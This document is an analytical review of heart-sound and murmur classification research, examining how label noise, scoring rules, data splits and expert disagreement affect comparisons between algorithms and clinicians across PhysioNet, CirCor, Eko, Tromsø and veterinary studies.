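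Reyna and colleagues ranked entries in this task by estimated cost per patient. They assumed that a treatment costs 10,000 and a missed or late one 50,000, and added a charge for each patient an expert examines. Because missed disease is so expensive, referring most patients lowers the total cost. McDonald and colleagues calculated that referring 78% of patients at random would cost 12,581 per patient on the training data, whereas referring those the physiologist had labelled "present" or "unknown" would cost 16,083. Their entry had a lower cost, 11,050, mainly because it was tuned to refer far more people. On the test set, 19 teams did worse than a well-chosen rule for referring patients at random.

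### Why the scores levelled off

Dozens of teams tried different methods on the murmur task, but the best scores were close together and combining the entries barely helped. The results might look like this if the physiologist had mislabelled a fair number of patients, but they are not proof that labelling errors limited the scores.

But the results could also look like this with perfect labels. All the teams trained on the same 942 cases, which is very few for the large neural networks that many of them used. McDonald and colleagues found that many entries did far better on the training data than on the test data, a sign that they had memorised cases. Reyna and colleagues also retrained the 53 entries on shuffled labels, which should greatly lower the score of any program that learns from its training data. Eighteen either crashed or scored at least as well as before. Combining entries can't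 improve the score much if they all fail on the same patients, and faint murmurs in noisy recordings are hard for any program. The "unknown" class also lowers every score.

A ceiling on classifier scores would be convincing if someone could calculate it independently and show that the scores stopped there. Calculating it requires an estimate of the physiologist's error rate, which a single set of labels can't provide.

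Low scores on the second task are even weaker evidence of bad labels, because so much heart disease can't be heard. Reyna and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that the task is difficult from recordings alone. Errors in the disease labels may have lowered the scores a little further, but this can't be checked either, because the organisers did not know how many experts supplied the labels.

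The disease labels can, however, be used to examine the algorithm's disagreements with the physiologist. McDonald and colleagues tested the algorithm's murmur answers against the disease labels as they had tested the physiologist's, again counting "unknown" as positive. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 55.5% and a specificity of 77.4%, compared with the physiologist's 42.3% and 88.9%. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It was 0.328 for the algorithm and 0.312 for the physiologist.

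The algorithm flagged 363 patients and the physiologist 247. If the algorithm's disagreements with the physiologist had been unrelated to disease, its index would have dropped to roughly 0.2. It didn't drop at all, so some of the answers the competition counted as errors must have reflected real heart disease. The algorithm may have detected faint murmurs that the physiologist missed, or something else more common in sick children, such as a fast heartbeat. Only further listening to those recordings could determine which.

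McDonald and colleagues criticise the organisers for relying on one clinician instead of a board of reviewers. They suggest looking for mislabelled recordings among those where a large majority of the teams disagreed with the label. This would be an easy way to find occasional slips, but it would be much less useful for finding the physiologist's habits, since every team trained on that person's labels and may have learned the same habits. McDonald and colleagues also recommend using echocardiography to identify the murmurs that come from disease, because referring every child with an innocent murmur could overwhelm specialist clinics.

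### From several recordings to one answer

Most CirCor patients have recordings from several positions, but the competition scored one answer per patient. Each team therefore needed a rule for combining its results, and the choice of rule could change the score considerably. McDonald and colleagues reported a murmur if their algorithm found one in any recording. This makes sense because a murmur may be audible at only one position, but each additional recording adds another chance of a false alarm. If an algorithm wrongly reports a murmur in 5% of normal recordings, and its errors are independent, it will flag 19% of murmur-free patients who have four recordings.

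Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, measured the rule's effect on two programs from the 2022 competition, which they rebuilt and tested on the public data. One of them, HMS-Net, splits each recording into short windows. It labels a recording "present" if the windows with a murmur add up to at least three seconds, and a patient "present" if any of their recordings is. On clean recordings, this rule scored 2.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than a simple majority vote, the same as the gap between first and twelfth place in the 2022 ranking.

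The program was the same under both rules. Its own rule found 30.7 points more of the patients labelled "present" and 19.1 points fewer of those labelled "unknown", which raises the score under the competition's weights. When Ladislaus and colleagues added random spikes of noise to 5% of the signal, the gap between the two rules grew to 16.8 points. The results from different windows increasingly conflicted, but much of this did not show in the score from the program's own rule.

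The weights can also hide a fall in ordinary accuracy. After extra training on noisy recordings, HMS-Net's ordinary accuracy under mild spikes fell by 8.3 points, but its weighted accuracy fell by only 0.7. It reported murmurs more often, so it found more of the real ones and raised more false alarms. A small difference between two weighted accuracies may therefore reflect the choice of rule or a greater tendency to output "present".

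### Scores since the competitions

The best current score on either benchmark is unclear, because most later work doesn't use the competitions' hidden test sets. The 2016 test set never became public, and the 2022 one was still unavailable when McDonald and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers usually split the public training data in their own ways instead, so their scores are hard to compare with each other or with the official results.

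Scores on the public 2016 data also tend to be too high. In the follow-up work that Clifford and colleagues reviewed, one program scored 0.893 in cross-validation but 0.803 on the hidden test set, and another scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in cross-validation but 0.801 on the hidden set. The best result from that phase was 0.855, just below the winning score of 0.860. A newer program reported to score 95% on the public recordings may be no better than the programs behind those two results.

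The competition's validation set poses a further risk because it consists of about 300 copies of training recordings. *DTF-STCANet* describes the collection as 3,541 recordings, while *A Robust and Efficient Workflow for Heart Valve Disease Detection* counts 3,240 in the training folders. The difference is almost exactly the size of the validation set, so the larger total probably includes the copies. Anyone who splits all 3,541 at random will test a program partly on recordings it was trained on.

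On CirCor, Ladislaus and colleagues recently obtained 0.802 with their rebuilt HMS-Net on clean recordings. The original HMS-Net entry scored 0.776 on the hidden test set in 2022, but the two results come from different patients, so the higher score doesn't show an improvement. Both results are also weak evidence of what a newer model could do, since the design dates from 2022.

### The shortage of gallop recordings

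Neither collection can test whether a program recognises a gallop. The 2016 labels don't include a diagnosis, and CirCor's detailed descriptions cover only murmurs. In both, the marks within each heartbeat show S1, systole, S2 and diastole, but not a third or fourth heart sound. Reporting an S3 in a CirCor patient therefore has no effect on a program's score.

Smaller collections offer little more. Oliveira and colleagues report that one part of the PASCAL database, which volunteers recorded with a smartphone app, has a class called "extra heart sound". Another popular set contains 1,000 clips that Yaseen and colleagues gathered from books and websites. It has 200 clips for each of four valve problems, 200 normal clips and no gallops. *A Robust and Efficient Workflow for Heart Valve Disease Detection* says the set's makers excluded noisy or distorted clips. The set therefore tests programs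 on clear examples, with few of the doubtful sounds that listeners disagree about.

Tseng, Ko and Jaw (2012), in *Detection of the third and fourth heart sounds using Hilbert-Huang transform*, looked for recordings to test a gallop detector. A Johns Hopkins University database of up to 800 records had about 15 with an S3 or S4, and other databases had one or two each. They used 13 of the Johns Hopkins records and reported that their method detected 90% of the heartbeats with an S3 and 94% of those with an S4.

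Those percentages come from 62 heartbeats with an S3, in 11 patients, and 18 with an S4, in three. Every patient in the test had at least one of the two sounds, so the results don't show how often the method would report a gallop in somebody who has neither. The patients were 6 to 22 years old, an age at which an S3 is often normal. The test included no older patients with heart failure, in whom doctors most need to recognise a gallop and often disagree about it.

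## Algorithms and human listeners scored against the same labels

Neither competition ranked doctors alongside the programs, so the results can't show whether a program recognises murmurs better than a doctor does. A few other studies have scored both against the same labels, and in most of them the algorithm did at least as well as the doctors. But when the labels come from listening, the doctor or program with the highest score is the one that agrees most often with the people who supplied the labels, and it may not be the best at recognising murmurs.

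### How an algorithm can win without hearing better

Suppose a panel of cardiologists reports a murmur in the 30% of recordings where it is most audible. Another cardiologist ranks the recordings in the same order but reports a murmur in only the top 20%. They agree on 90% of recordings and, as in the earlier example, differ only in their thresholds. An algorithm trained on the panel's labels has learned to report a murmur in 30% of recordings, but it misses a tenth of the panel's murmurs and raises an equal number of false alarms, so it agrees with the panel on 94%. The algorithm scores four points higher, although the cardiologist is the better listener and would have matched the panel on every recording by using the same threshold.

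Researchers can allow for this by varying the algorithm's threshold and plotting its sensitivity and specificity at each setting. The line is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. A cardiologist whose sensitivity and specificity lie above the curve has done better than the algorithm could at any threshold. The cardiologist in the example would be above it, because they never report a murmur that the panel doesn't. The curve can't correct for other habits the algorithm may have learned from the panel, such as ignoring a certain type of murmur.

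Algorithms also have a real advantage in that they normally give the same answer every time they process the same file. Andersen's listeners changed 17% of their answers within minutes, and that alone made them disagree with the reference on 8.5% of recordings. An algorithm could outscore such listeners just by being consistent.

The meaning of "better than clinicians" therefore depends on who supplied the labels, whether the same people also labeled the algorithm's training data, and whether the clinicians had the same task as the algorithm.

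### The Tromsø annotators and their model

Waaler and colleagues trained a neural network on the grades of the two Tromsø GPs, who had agreed on 94.2% of recordings (kappa 0.717). As a human benchmark, the researchers used one GP's grades to predict which recordings the other had graded 2 or higher, with an AUC of 0.933. The network predicted which recordings had an average grade of 2 or higher, with an AUC of 0.969.

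The network and the GPs were scored against different targets, so the results don't show that the network judged murmurs better than a GP did. For the network, a recording counted as a clear murmur only if the two GPs' grades averaged at least 2. If one GP gave a recording grade 3 and the other heard nothing, the average is 1.5 and the recording doesn't count. In the human comparison, the same recording counts as a clear murmur that the GP being tested missed completely, provided the other GP was the one who heard it. Averaging therefore removes many of the worst disagreements from the murmurs that the network had to find.

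An average also contains less random error than a single grade. Suppose each GP's grade is the murmur's true loudness plus an independent random error, and the two GPs' grades correlate at 0.80. The table shows how other listeners would compare.

| Listener | Correlation with one GP's grades | Correlation with the two GPs' average |
|---|---|---|
| A third listener, exactly as good as the GPs | 0.80 | 0.84 |
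| A perfect listener | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| One of the two GPs | 0.80 (with the other GP) | 0.95 |

The third listener is no better than the GPs but seems better when scored against the average of the GPs' grades. Scoring the GPs against that average too would still be unfair, because each GP's own grade makes up half of it. In this example, each GP would then score higher than a perfect listener.

The answer format also favoured the network. The GPs graded in whole numbers and gave most recordings a 0. If the first GP gave a clear murmur grade 0, that recording tied with nearly all the normal ones, and the AUC counts each tie as half right. Doing this with 10% of the clear murmurs would lower the GP's AUC by about 0.05. The network's output was continuous, so a slightly suspicious recording could rank above a clean one without being classed as a murmur.

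The network had also learned from thousands of these two GPs' labels. For a fairer test, the researchers could have trained it on the first GP's labels alone, then scored both the network and the first GP against the second GP's grades. The network would still have had an advantage because its output is continuous.

The network was trained to detect murmurs, and Waaler and colleagues then tested how well its output predicted valve disease on echocardiography.

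| Target | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clear murmur, according to the GPs | 0.969 |
| Aortic stenosis, mild or worse | 0.979 |
| Narrowed mitral valve, mild or worse | 0.922 |
| Leaking aortic valve, moderate or worse | 0.634 |
| Mitral regurgitation, moderate or worse | 0.549 |

For aortic stenosis, the researchers combined the predicted murmur grades from all four positions into an estimate of the pressure difference across the valve. This gave a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 94.5%. The researchers compare these figures favourably with the averages of 90.0% and 71.1% for three cardiologists in an American study. However, those cardiologists had different patients, heard one recording per patient and said only whether there was a murmur, with no formula for turning murmurs into a prediction of stenosis. Among the Tromsø participants, the GPs had heard a murmur in 47 of the 51 people with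 aortic stenosis, or 92%, so the network's sensitivity was no higher than theirs. The GPs heard murmurs in about a fifth of all participants, most of whom had no stenosis, but nobody had asked them which murmurs came from stenosis.

The network was very good at detecting murmurs but barely better than guessing at detecting mitral regurgitation. Waaler and colleagues think most of these leaks produced no recognisable sound. Leaks in people with symptoms were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.711. A network trained directly on mitral regurgitation might do better, because this one was trained only to grade murmurs and could not use other clues, such as a soft first heart sound.

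The AUC of 0.922 for narrowed mitral valves is surprising, since the GPs had not heard the expected diastolic murmur in any of these patients. Seven of the 13 also had aortic stenosis, so the network may often have been detecting the aortic murmur instead. But three of the ten patients it flagged had no other significant valve disease. With so few cases, it could have flagged those three by chance.

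### Eko's comparisons with cardiologists

The American study, *Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection* (Chorba, Shapiro and colleagues, 2021), tested an algorithm from Eko, a Californian company that sells digital stethoscopes. An earlier version, *A Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection* (2020), discloses that Eko sponsored and partly funded the work, that eight of the authors were Eko employees and that another received equity in the company. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also provided grants. Eko's announcement of the results, *Eko's AI Analysis Algorithm Validated as a Clinical Tool*, calls the study "NIH-sponsored".

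One clear strength of the study is that different people labelled the training and test recordings. A single physician labelled the 5,878 training recordings. Three cardiologists, each with at least ten years' practice, then labelled 1,774 test recordings from 373 patients. They listened through headphones while looking at the trace, and when they disagreed about a murmur, the majority decided. The algorithm could not have learned these cardiologists' individual habits, though it may have learned habits they shared with the physician.

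The algorithm rejected 226 recordings as too poor to judge. On the other 1,548, it had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 91.4%, so it matched the cardiologists' majority vote on about 85%. The three cardiologists' kappa was only 0.478. If they reported murmurs about as often as the majority vote did, in 42% of recordings, then two of them agreed on about 75% of recordings on average, and the vote was split on about 38%. Each split vote has one dissenter, so the average cardiologist would have matched the majority on about 87%.

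That is slightly better than the algorithm, but each cardiologist had cast one of the three votes. When two cardiologists agreed, the third gave the same answer about 83% of the time, which is a fairer comparison. The algorithm scored 85% on a set that included many recordings on which the cardiologists were split, so it was probably at least as good as one of them at predicting what the others would say. However, the cardiologists may have had a harder set if the kappa includes the recordings that the algorithm rejected.

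If the cardiologists' errors were independent, 75% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time and the majority about 6%. A perfect algorithm would then score 94%, and one that scores 85% would have a true accuracy of about 90%, higher than a typical cardiologist on the panel. This depends on the cardiologists rarely making the same mistakes, which is doubtful for faint murmurs. But the algorithm's score was probably still well below any ceiling the labels imposed.

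When Chorba and colleagues left out grade 1 murmurs, the faintest, sensitivity rose from 76.3% to 90.0%. For it to rise this much, at least 100 of the roughly 155 murmurs the algorithm missed must have been grade 1. These were probably the hardest murmurs to detect and the least reliably labelled, so the algorithm may have been right about some of them. Leaving them out also favoured the algorithm, because the researchers removed doubtful recordings only from those labelled "murmur". If one cardiologist heard a faint murmur and the other two heard nothing, the recording stayed in the test, labelled normal.

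Chorba and colleagues also tested the algorithm and the cardiologists against echocardiography. For aortic stenosis, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 86.0%, and the three cardiologists' results were just below its ROC curve. For mitral regurgitation, it had a sensitivity of 66.2% and a specificity of 94.6%, and the cardiologists' results were on or below the curve. The cardiologists labelled only some of the patients, and for aortic stenosis they sometimes heard a different recording from the one the algorithm analysed.

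The patients were also easier to tell apart than those in ordinary practice, because the study compared people with moderate-to-severe disease or worse to people with healthy hearts. That probably explains much of the difference between its AUC of 0.865 for mitral regurgitation and the 0.549 in Tromsø. The two algorithms detected clear murmurs about equally well. When Chorba and colleagues counted every rejected recording as an error, sensitivity for aortic stenosis fell to 84% and specificity to 80%. This is a worst case, since an algorithm forced to classify these recordings would get some of them right.

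*Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Murmurs Associated With Structural Heart Disease* (Prince, Maidens and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage over clinicians for a later set of Eko algorithms. Prince, Maidens and at least two co-authors had been Eko employees in 2020. Ten clinicians judged some of the recordings from a test set of 615 people. Their average accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 84.7% for the algorithm, and Prince and colleagues describe the variation between clinicians as substantial.

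Individual clinicians can do better than an algorithm that beats their average. In an earlier Eko test on children's murmurs, Maidens and Slamon found that a neural network was clearly better than one of five cardiologists and clearly worse than another. The 6.8-point gap in the 2023 study is also smaller than the 8.5 points that Andersen's listeners lost through inconsistency alone. Much of the algorithm's lead may therefore come from consistency. That would still be useful to a patient, but it would not show that the algorithm can detect murmurs that a careful cardiologist can't.

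The labels in this test set combine listening with echocardiography. According to *Foundation models for cardiovascular disease detection via biosignals from digital stethoscopes* (2024), by Mathew, Barbosa and colleagues, who also work for Eko, a recording counts as positive only if a panel of experts heard a murmur and the echocardiogram showed structural heart disease. Echocardiography therefore keeps innocent murmurs from being labelled positive, but it cannot correct the label when the panel misses a murmur caused by disease. An algorithm that detects a murmur the panel missed is marked wrong even if the patient has a diseased valve.

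Mathew and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.983 on the same test set. No model could score that high if many of the labels contained random errors, so such errors are unlikely to be the main reason the ten clinicians scored 77.9%. The clinicians may have made real mistakes, or they may have used a different threshold from the panel. Mathew and colleagues labelled their training recordings by the same rule as the test set, so their model could learn the panel's threshold.

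Leaving out disputed recordings can also raise scores. A 2025 summary from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes an Eko test set that also came from 615 people and may be largely the same one. Eko excluded 259 of its 2,460 recordings because the cardiologists could not agree on them. If an algorithm classified 85% of the remaining recordings correctly but only half of the excluded ones, its accuracy on the full set would be about 81%. Clinicians would probably score lower on the full set too, so the exclusions don't necessarily favour the algorithm. But the scores then describe only recordings that experts can agree on, where a second opinion is least needed.

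### Five veterinarians and a model for dogs

*Deep learning-driven automated detection of canine cardiac murmurs* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network with five veterinarians on the same 297 recordings from 60 dogs. It reports each veterinarian's result separately, which makes the comparison easier to judge. The researchers came from Seoul National University, Soongsil University and the company Smartsound.

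| Listener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian A | 93.6% | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Veterinarian B | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Veterinarian C | 86.2% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| Veterinarian D | 84.0% | 87.2% | 85.2% |
| Veterinarian E | 92.6% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Average of the five | 86.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Network | 89.9% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

The network scored 4.8 points above the average veterinarian but slightly below veterinarian E. Lee and colleagues had trained it four times from different random starting points and used the best version in this comparison. The four versions averaged 87.8%, only 1.7 points above the average veterinarian, a difference of about five recordings out of 297.

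Even the 4.8-point gap is less certain than the number of recordings suggests, because up to six came from the same dog. If a dog has an unusual murmur or a wrong label, a listener can be marked wrong on several recordings at once. The study's confidence intervals and significance tests treat the recordings as independent, so they make the results look more precise than they are.

The veterinarians and the network also had slightly different tasks. The labels came from veterinarians who had examined the dogs with an ordinary stethoscope, whereas the five veterinarians being tested heard only recordings. They had a training session with labelled examples, which should have helped them adjust. The network had learned from 1,972 recordings how this hospital's live examinations corresponded to the sound files. That helps it predict an examiner's label but doesn't show that it can interpret heart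 sounds better than the veterinarians.

The veterinarians' answers also suggest that some labels did not match the recordings. Their kappa of 0.614 corresponds to about 82% agreement between any two of them. If they had disagreed with the labels independently of one another, agreement would have been only about 76%, so several veterinarians must have disagreed with the label on the same recordings. Perhaps the examiner heard a murmur that the microphone didn't pick up, or perhaps the examiner was wrong. These may also have been the most difficult recordings. The scoring counted every such answer as a mistake by the veterinarians.

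Echocardiography could not settle these cases fairly, because only dogs with an audible murmur were scanned. If the examiner missed a murmur, the dog was labelled normal without a scan. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a "circular validation bias" and say that their figures mainly reflect agreement with clinical auscultation. They also excluded 26% of the recordings collected for the test because of poor quality, so neither the veterinarians nor the network was tested on the worst ones.

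### Four-second clips from the 2016 collection

The largest gap between people and an algorithm appears in *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (Bao, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which mainly aimed to create artificial heart sounds. To check whether these sounded real, two cardiologists listened to 60 four-second clips. Twenty were artificial and 40 came from the 2016 PhysioNet collection, half of them labelled "normal" and half "abnormal". The researchers had also trained a neural network on clips from the same collection.

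| Listener | Abnormal clips recognised | Normal clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist A | 5 of 20 (25%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Cardiologist B | 3 of 20 (15%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Network, on a larger test set | 472 of 540 (87.4%) | 1,811 of 1,935 (93.6%) |

The network and the cardiologists were scored on different clips, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Cardiologist A recognised only about half of the abnormal clips even at the top of a 95% confidence interval. Cardiologist B labelled 15% of the abnormal clips and 10% of the normal clips as abnormal, which is close to guessing.

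Bao and colleagues suggest that the clips were too short, and the cardiologists said they had little confidence in judging them. A four-second clip contains about five heartbeats. This may be too few to get used to the sound or notice a murmur that comes and goes, though many murmurs recur with every beat. The researchers also adjusted all the clips to the same peak volume, which removed loudness as a clue. The short clips and the volume adjustment probably lowered the cardiologists' scores, but they don't explain why the network did so much better, because its clips were just as short and adjusted in the same way.

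The labels account for more of the gap between the cardiologists and the network. "Abnormal" here means heart disease, audible or not, so a cardiologist can hear a clip correctly and still be marked wrong. If only a third of the abnormal clips contained an audible sign of disease, a cardiologist who caught every one would still recognise only 33% of the abnormal clips. The network had 11,785 labelled clips from which to learn what else the label might depend on, but the two cardiologists had no way of learning this.

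The network may have detected signs of disease too subtle for people to hear, but it could also have used differences between recording devices, which are closely related to the labels in this collection. The hypothetical program described earlier, which uses only a recording's source and device, would have a Youden's index of up to 0.77 on the competition's clear test recordings, compared with 0.81 for the network on its own test clips. Bao and colleagues filtered out frequencies below 20 Hz and above 500 Hz, which would remove some of a device's background noise but not its effect on the heart sounds.

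The data split could also have helped the network. All the clips from one recording were in the same set, but the 2016 collection has about four recordings per person. If the same person's recordings were in both the training and test sets, the network could have recognised that person's heartbeat and repeated the label from training.

Bao and colleagues created the artificial clips with a program trained on the same labels. The network classified 70.4% of 500 artificial "abnormal" clips as abnormal. The cardiologists were given ten, and one heard an abnormality in two of them while the other heard one in only a single clip. The program may have reproduced something that distinguishes the two labels but doesn't sound like disease to a cardiologist. This could be a difference between devices or a real sign of disease that people can't hear.

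Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the network without recordings from one source, then testing both the network and the cardiologists on that source's clips. If the network's advantage came from recognising devices or people, most of that advantage should disappear.

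## Experiments in relabelling recordings by several experts

If faulty labels lower a classifier's score, replacing them with better ones should raise it. Bisgin and colleagues tried this with recordings of dogs' hearts, and all three of their classifiers improved greatly. But they changed the labels and the choice of recordings at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

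### Five assessments of 140 recordings

The researchers had one ten-second recording from each of 140 small dogs with a murmur from myxomatous mitral valve disease, in which the mitral valve thickens and leaks. The vet who made the recording had graded the murmur as mild, moderate or loud/thrilling.

Three veterinary cardiologists then listened independently, using standardised headphones. They first marked recordings that were too poor to judge. For the others, they chose between a healthy heart, a murmur from this disease and a murmur from another cause, and graded the loudness if it was this disease. Two of them, experts A and B, later went through all 140 again, so each recording had five new labels. The researchers filtered the recordings in four steps:

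1. They removed 26 recordings as poor in quality or as having a murmur from another cause.
2. They removed two that sounded healthy.
3. They removed 26 for which two different labels each appeared at least twice.
4. They removed 16 with three or more different labels.

These counts come from the study's table of agreement, but the study's text gives 30 for the first two steps together and 14 for the last. At least four of the five labels matched in each of the 70 remaining recordings, and that majority label replaced the vet's. The final set had 25 mild, 10 moderate and 35 loud murmurs. Only 33 of the original 140 recordings had received five identical murmur grades.

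The three cardiologists had unequal influence on the filter. If expert A graded a murmur loud both times and everyone else graded it mild, step 3 removed the recording. If only the third cardiologist, who listened once, graded it loud, the recording stayed and was labelled "mild".

### Why agreement rose

Bisgin and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares every pair of labels for the same recording and corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha works with any number of listeners and can treat mild versus loud as a worse disagreement than mild versus moderate. The published values are consistent with the simpler version, which counts all disagreements equally.

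Alpha across the five labels for each recording was 0.46 on the 140 recordings and 0.68 on the 70 left after filtering. Between expert A's two passes, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, and between expert B's, from 0.55 to 0.72. The five-label figures slightly overstate agreement between different people, because two of the ten pairs of labels compare an expert with themselves. Without those pairs, alpha would be roughly 0.42 before filtering and 0.65 after.

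Almost all of the rise in alpha came from steps 3 and 4, which removed recordings because the labels disagreed. Removing poor and healthy recordings barely affected the overall alpha, which was 0.47 after step 2. None of the cardiologists changed an answer, so the rise doesn't mean that they became more consistent. If five people graded murmurs mild, moderate or loud by rolling dice, about 14% of recordings would have at least four matching labels, and alpha on those recordings would be about 0.45. The cardiologists agreed much more often than that, since half of their recordings were kept, but an alpha calculated after such a filter is not a fair measure of how reliable the labels are.

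### How much the classifiers improved

The researchers split the recordings into single heartbeats and trained three standard classifiers that each combine many decision trees. They trained each classifier once on 126 recordings with the vets' labels and once on about 56 filtered recordings with the majority labels. They tested both versions on the same 328 heartbeats, from about 14 recordings where the vet's label matched the majority label.

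| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 38.7% → 71.7% | 75.6% → 91.0% | 65.0% → 90.0% |
| AdaBoost | 42.7% → 69.7% | 77.5% → 90.0% | 67.3% → 88.0% |
| XGBoost | 42.1% → 80.6% | 75.4% → 93.5% | 64.6% → 92.3% |

These figures are averages over three yes-or-no questions, one for each grade, which makes the accuracies higher than the share of heartbeats graded correctly. XGBoost graded 154 of the 328 heartbeats correctly (47%) before relabelling and 290 (88%) after. Grading every heartbeat "loud" would have got 163 right, slightly more than XGBoost did before relabelling.

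XGBoost's sensitivity rose from 37.7% to 91.0% for mild murmurs and from 58.3% to 95.1% for loud ones. It rose less for moderate murmurs, from 30.2% to 55.8%, and the 43 heartbeats with moderate murmurs in the test probably came from just two dogs.

Better labels could explain the improvement, since a classifier can't learn what "mild" means if vets at different clinics use the word differently. But the second version was also trained on easier recordings, without the borderline murmurs that could have blurred the difference between grades. It did better with fewer than half as many recordings, so the filter helped training more than the loss of data hurt it.

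Filtering also changed the mix of grades. Moderate murmurs supplied 37% of the training heartbeats before filtering and 14% after, compared with 13% of the test heartbeats. The first version of XGBoost mislabelled 101 heartbeats as moderate, and the second mislabelled only eight. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the errors that disappeared. The second version may have learned to distinguish the grades better, or it may only have learned to predict "moderate" less often, which would make it less accurate in a clinic where moderate murmurs are common.

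Two more training runs would help separate these causes. One would use the filtered recordings with the vets' original labels, to show the effect of the new labels. The other would use the filtered recordings with the majority labels, but keep the original mix of grades. Bisgin and colleagues did neither, and they describe the work as a pilot study with too little data for cross-validation.

### Leaving disputed recordings out of the test

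Filtering disputed recordings out of the test set can also raise a classifier's score without improving the classifier. Suppose three cardiologists label 1,000 recordings, and the majority decides each label. They all agree on 700 recordings and split two to one on the other 300.

| | Correct on 700 unanimous | Correct on 300 split | Score on all 1,000 | Score without the split recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
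| Classifier 1 | 665 (95%) | 195 (65%) | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Classifier 2 | 651 (93%) | 225 (75%) | 87.6% | 93.0% |

Dropping the recordings on which the experts disagreed adds nine points to the first classifier's score and moves it from second place to first. The Eko algorithm's sensitivity rose similarly when Chorba and colleagues left out grade 1 murmurs.

This does not explain the gains in the dog study, because both versions of each classifier had the same test. But the final scores, including the 92.3% accuracy, apply only to recordings on which nearly all the cardiologists agreed, and not to the half of the collection that the filter removed.

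People's scores depend on disputed cases just as much. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time where the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time where they had split three to two. This is close to the prediction of the paper's simple model, in which another expert has a 60% chance of choosing an answer that three in five experts chose.

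Disputed cases can also hide real differences in skill. Elangovan and colleagues measured how well radiologists and AI models spotted medical devices such as tubes, using F1, which combines the share of devices found with the share of reported devices that were really there. The three radiologists scored 0.98 on unanimous cases, over 0.22 higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On cases split three to two, they scored 0.72, slightly below the AI models' average of about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is better than discarding the disputed cases, and needs no extra labelling if several people have already labelled them.

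### Ways to combine several opinions

Discarding recordings also increases the number of assessments needed for each usable label. The cardiologists in the dog study made 700 assessments to produce 70 usable labels. Other methods keep every recording but differ widely in how they treat faint murmurs. The table shows what happens when one of three listeners hears a grade 1 murmur and the other two hear none.

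| Method | Resulting label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Absent" | Two listeners, plus a third where they disagree |
| Any listener | "Present" | Up to three listeners |
| Discussion | Depends on what the others hear when they listen again | Three listeners, plus repeat listening and discussion |
| Average grade | 0.33 | Three listeners, who must all grade loudness |
| Spread of opinion | One-third "present" | Three listeners for a rough figure, more for a precise one |

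Majority voting removes occasional slips, but it also discards correct reports of murmurs that most listeners miss. If 40% of cardiologists would report a certain faint murmur, a majority of three will report it only 35% of the time. Accepting a report from any of the three raises this to 78%. But if each listener wrongly reports a murmur in 5% of normal recordings, independently of the others, this rule will mislabel 14% of them, compared with under 1% for majority voting.

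*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these methods on about 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image, and the researchers again used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the panels' combined answers matched.

| Finding | Two individuals | Majority votes | Any reader | After discussion |
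|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

No method was best for every finding. Radiologists often overlooked subtle fractures but accepted them once a colleague pointed them out, so discussion and the any-reader rule both worked well. They disagreed about how much fluid in the lungs was worth reporting, and discussion usually ended with the label "absent".

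If two listeners overlooked a faint murmur, they may hear it once a colleague tells them where in the heartbeat to listen. If they heard it but thought it too faint to count, they need an agreed threshold. The X-ray results can't show which method was most accurate, because a colleague can also persuade both panels to make the same mistake.

Discussion takes more time, though less than might be expected. In the X-ray study, two rounds of anonymous online comments settled 88% of disagreements, and each panel made at most nine readings per image. Anonymity was meant to stop senior or outspoken colleagues from dominating, which is a risk when doctors settle their differences face to face, as Andersen's reference panel did.

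A second panel may still reach a different conclusion. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), pairs of adjudicators checked some of the same medical text for errors. Because their agreement was low, the paper advises against treating an adjudicator's decision as the final truth.

For training, the choice between voting and discussion may matter little when few labels are in dispute. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared the two methods on images of dividing cells. A classifier had an F1 of 0.791 when trained and tested on majority-vote labels, and 0.790 when trained and tested on consensus labels. But the two methods' total counts of dividing cells differed by only 0.22%, so the classifier had nearly the same labels to learn from in both cases. Faint murmurs would probably produce many more disputed labels.

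Averaging grades retains some evidence of a faint murmur, as in the Tromsø labels, but it relies on everyone using the scale the same way. If one cardiologist grades a murmur mild and another loud, the average is "moderate", a grade neither gave. Chorba and colleagues used the median grade when all three cardiologists gave one, and the lower grade when only two did. Using the lower grade makes some murmurs look fainter than the cardiologists' average grade would, and could move a few into the grade 1 group that the researchers later left out.

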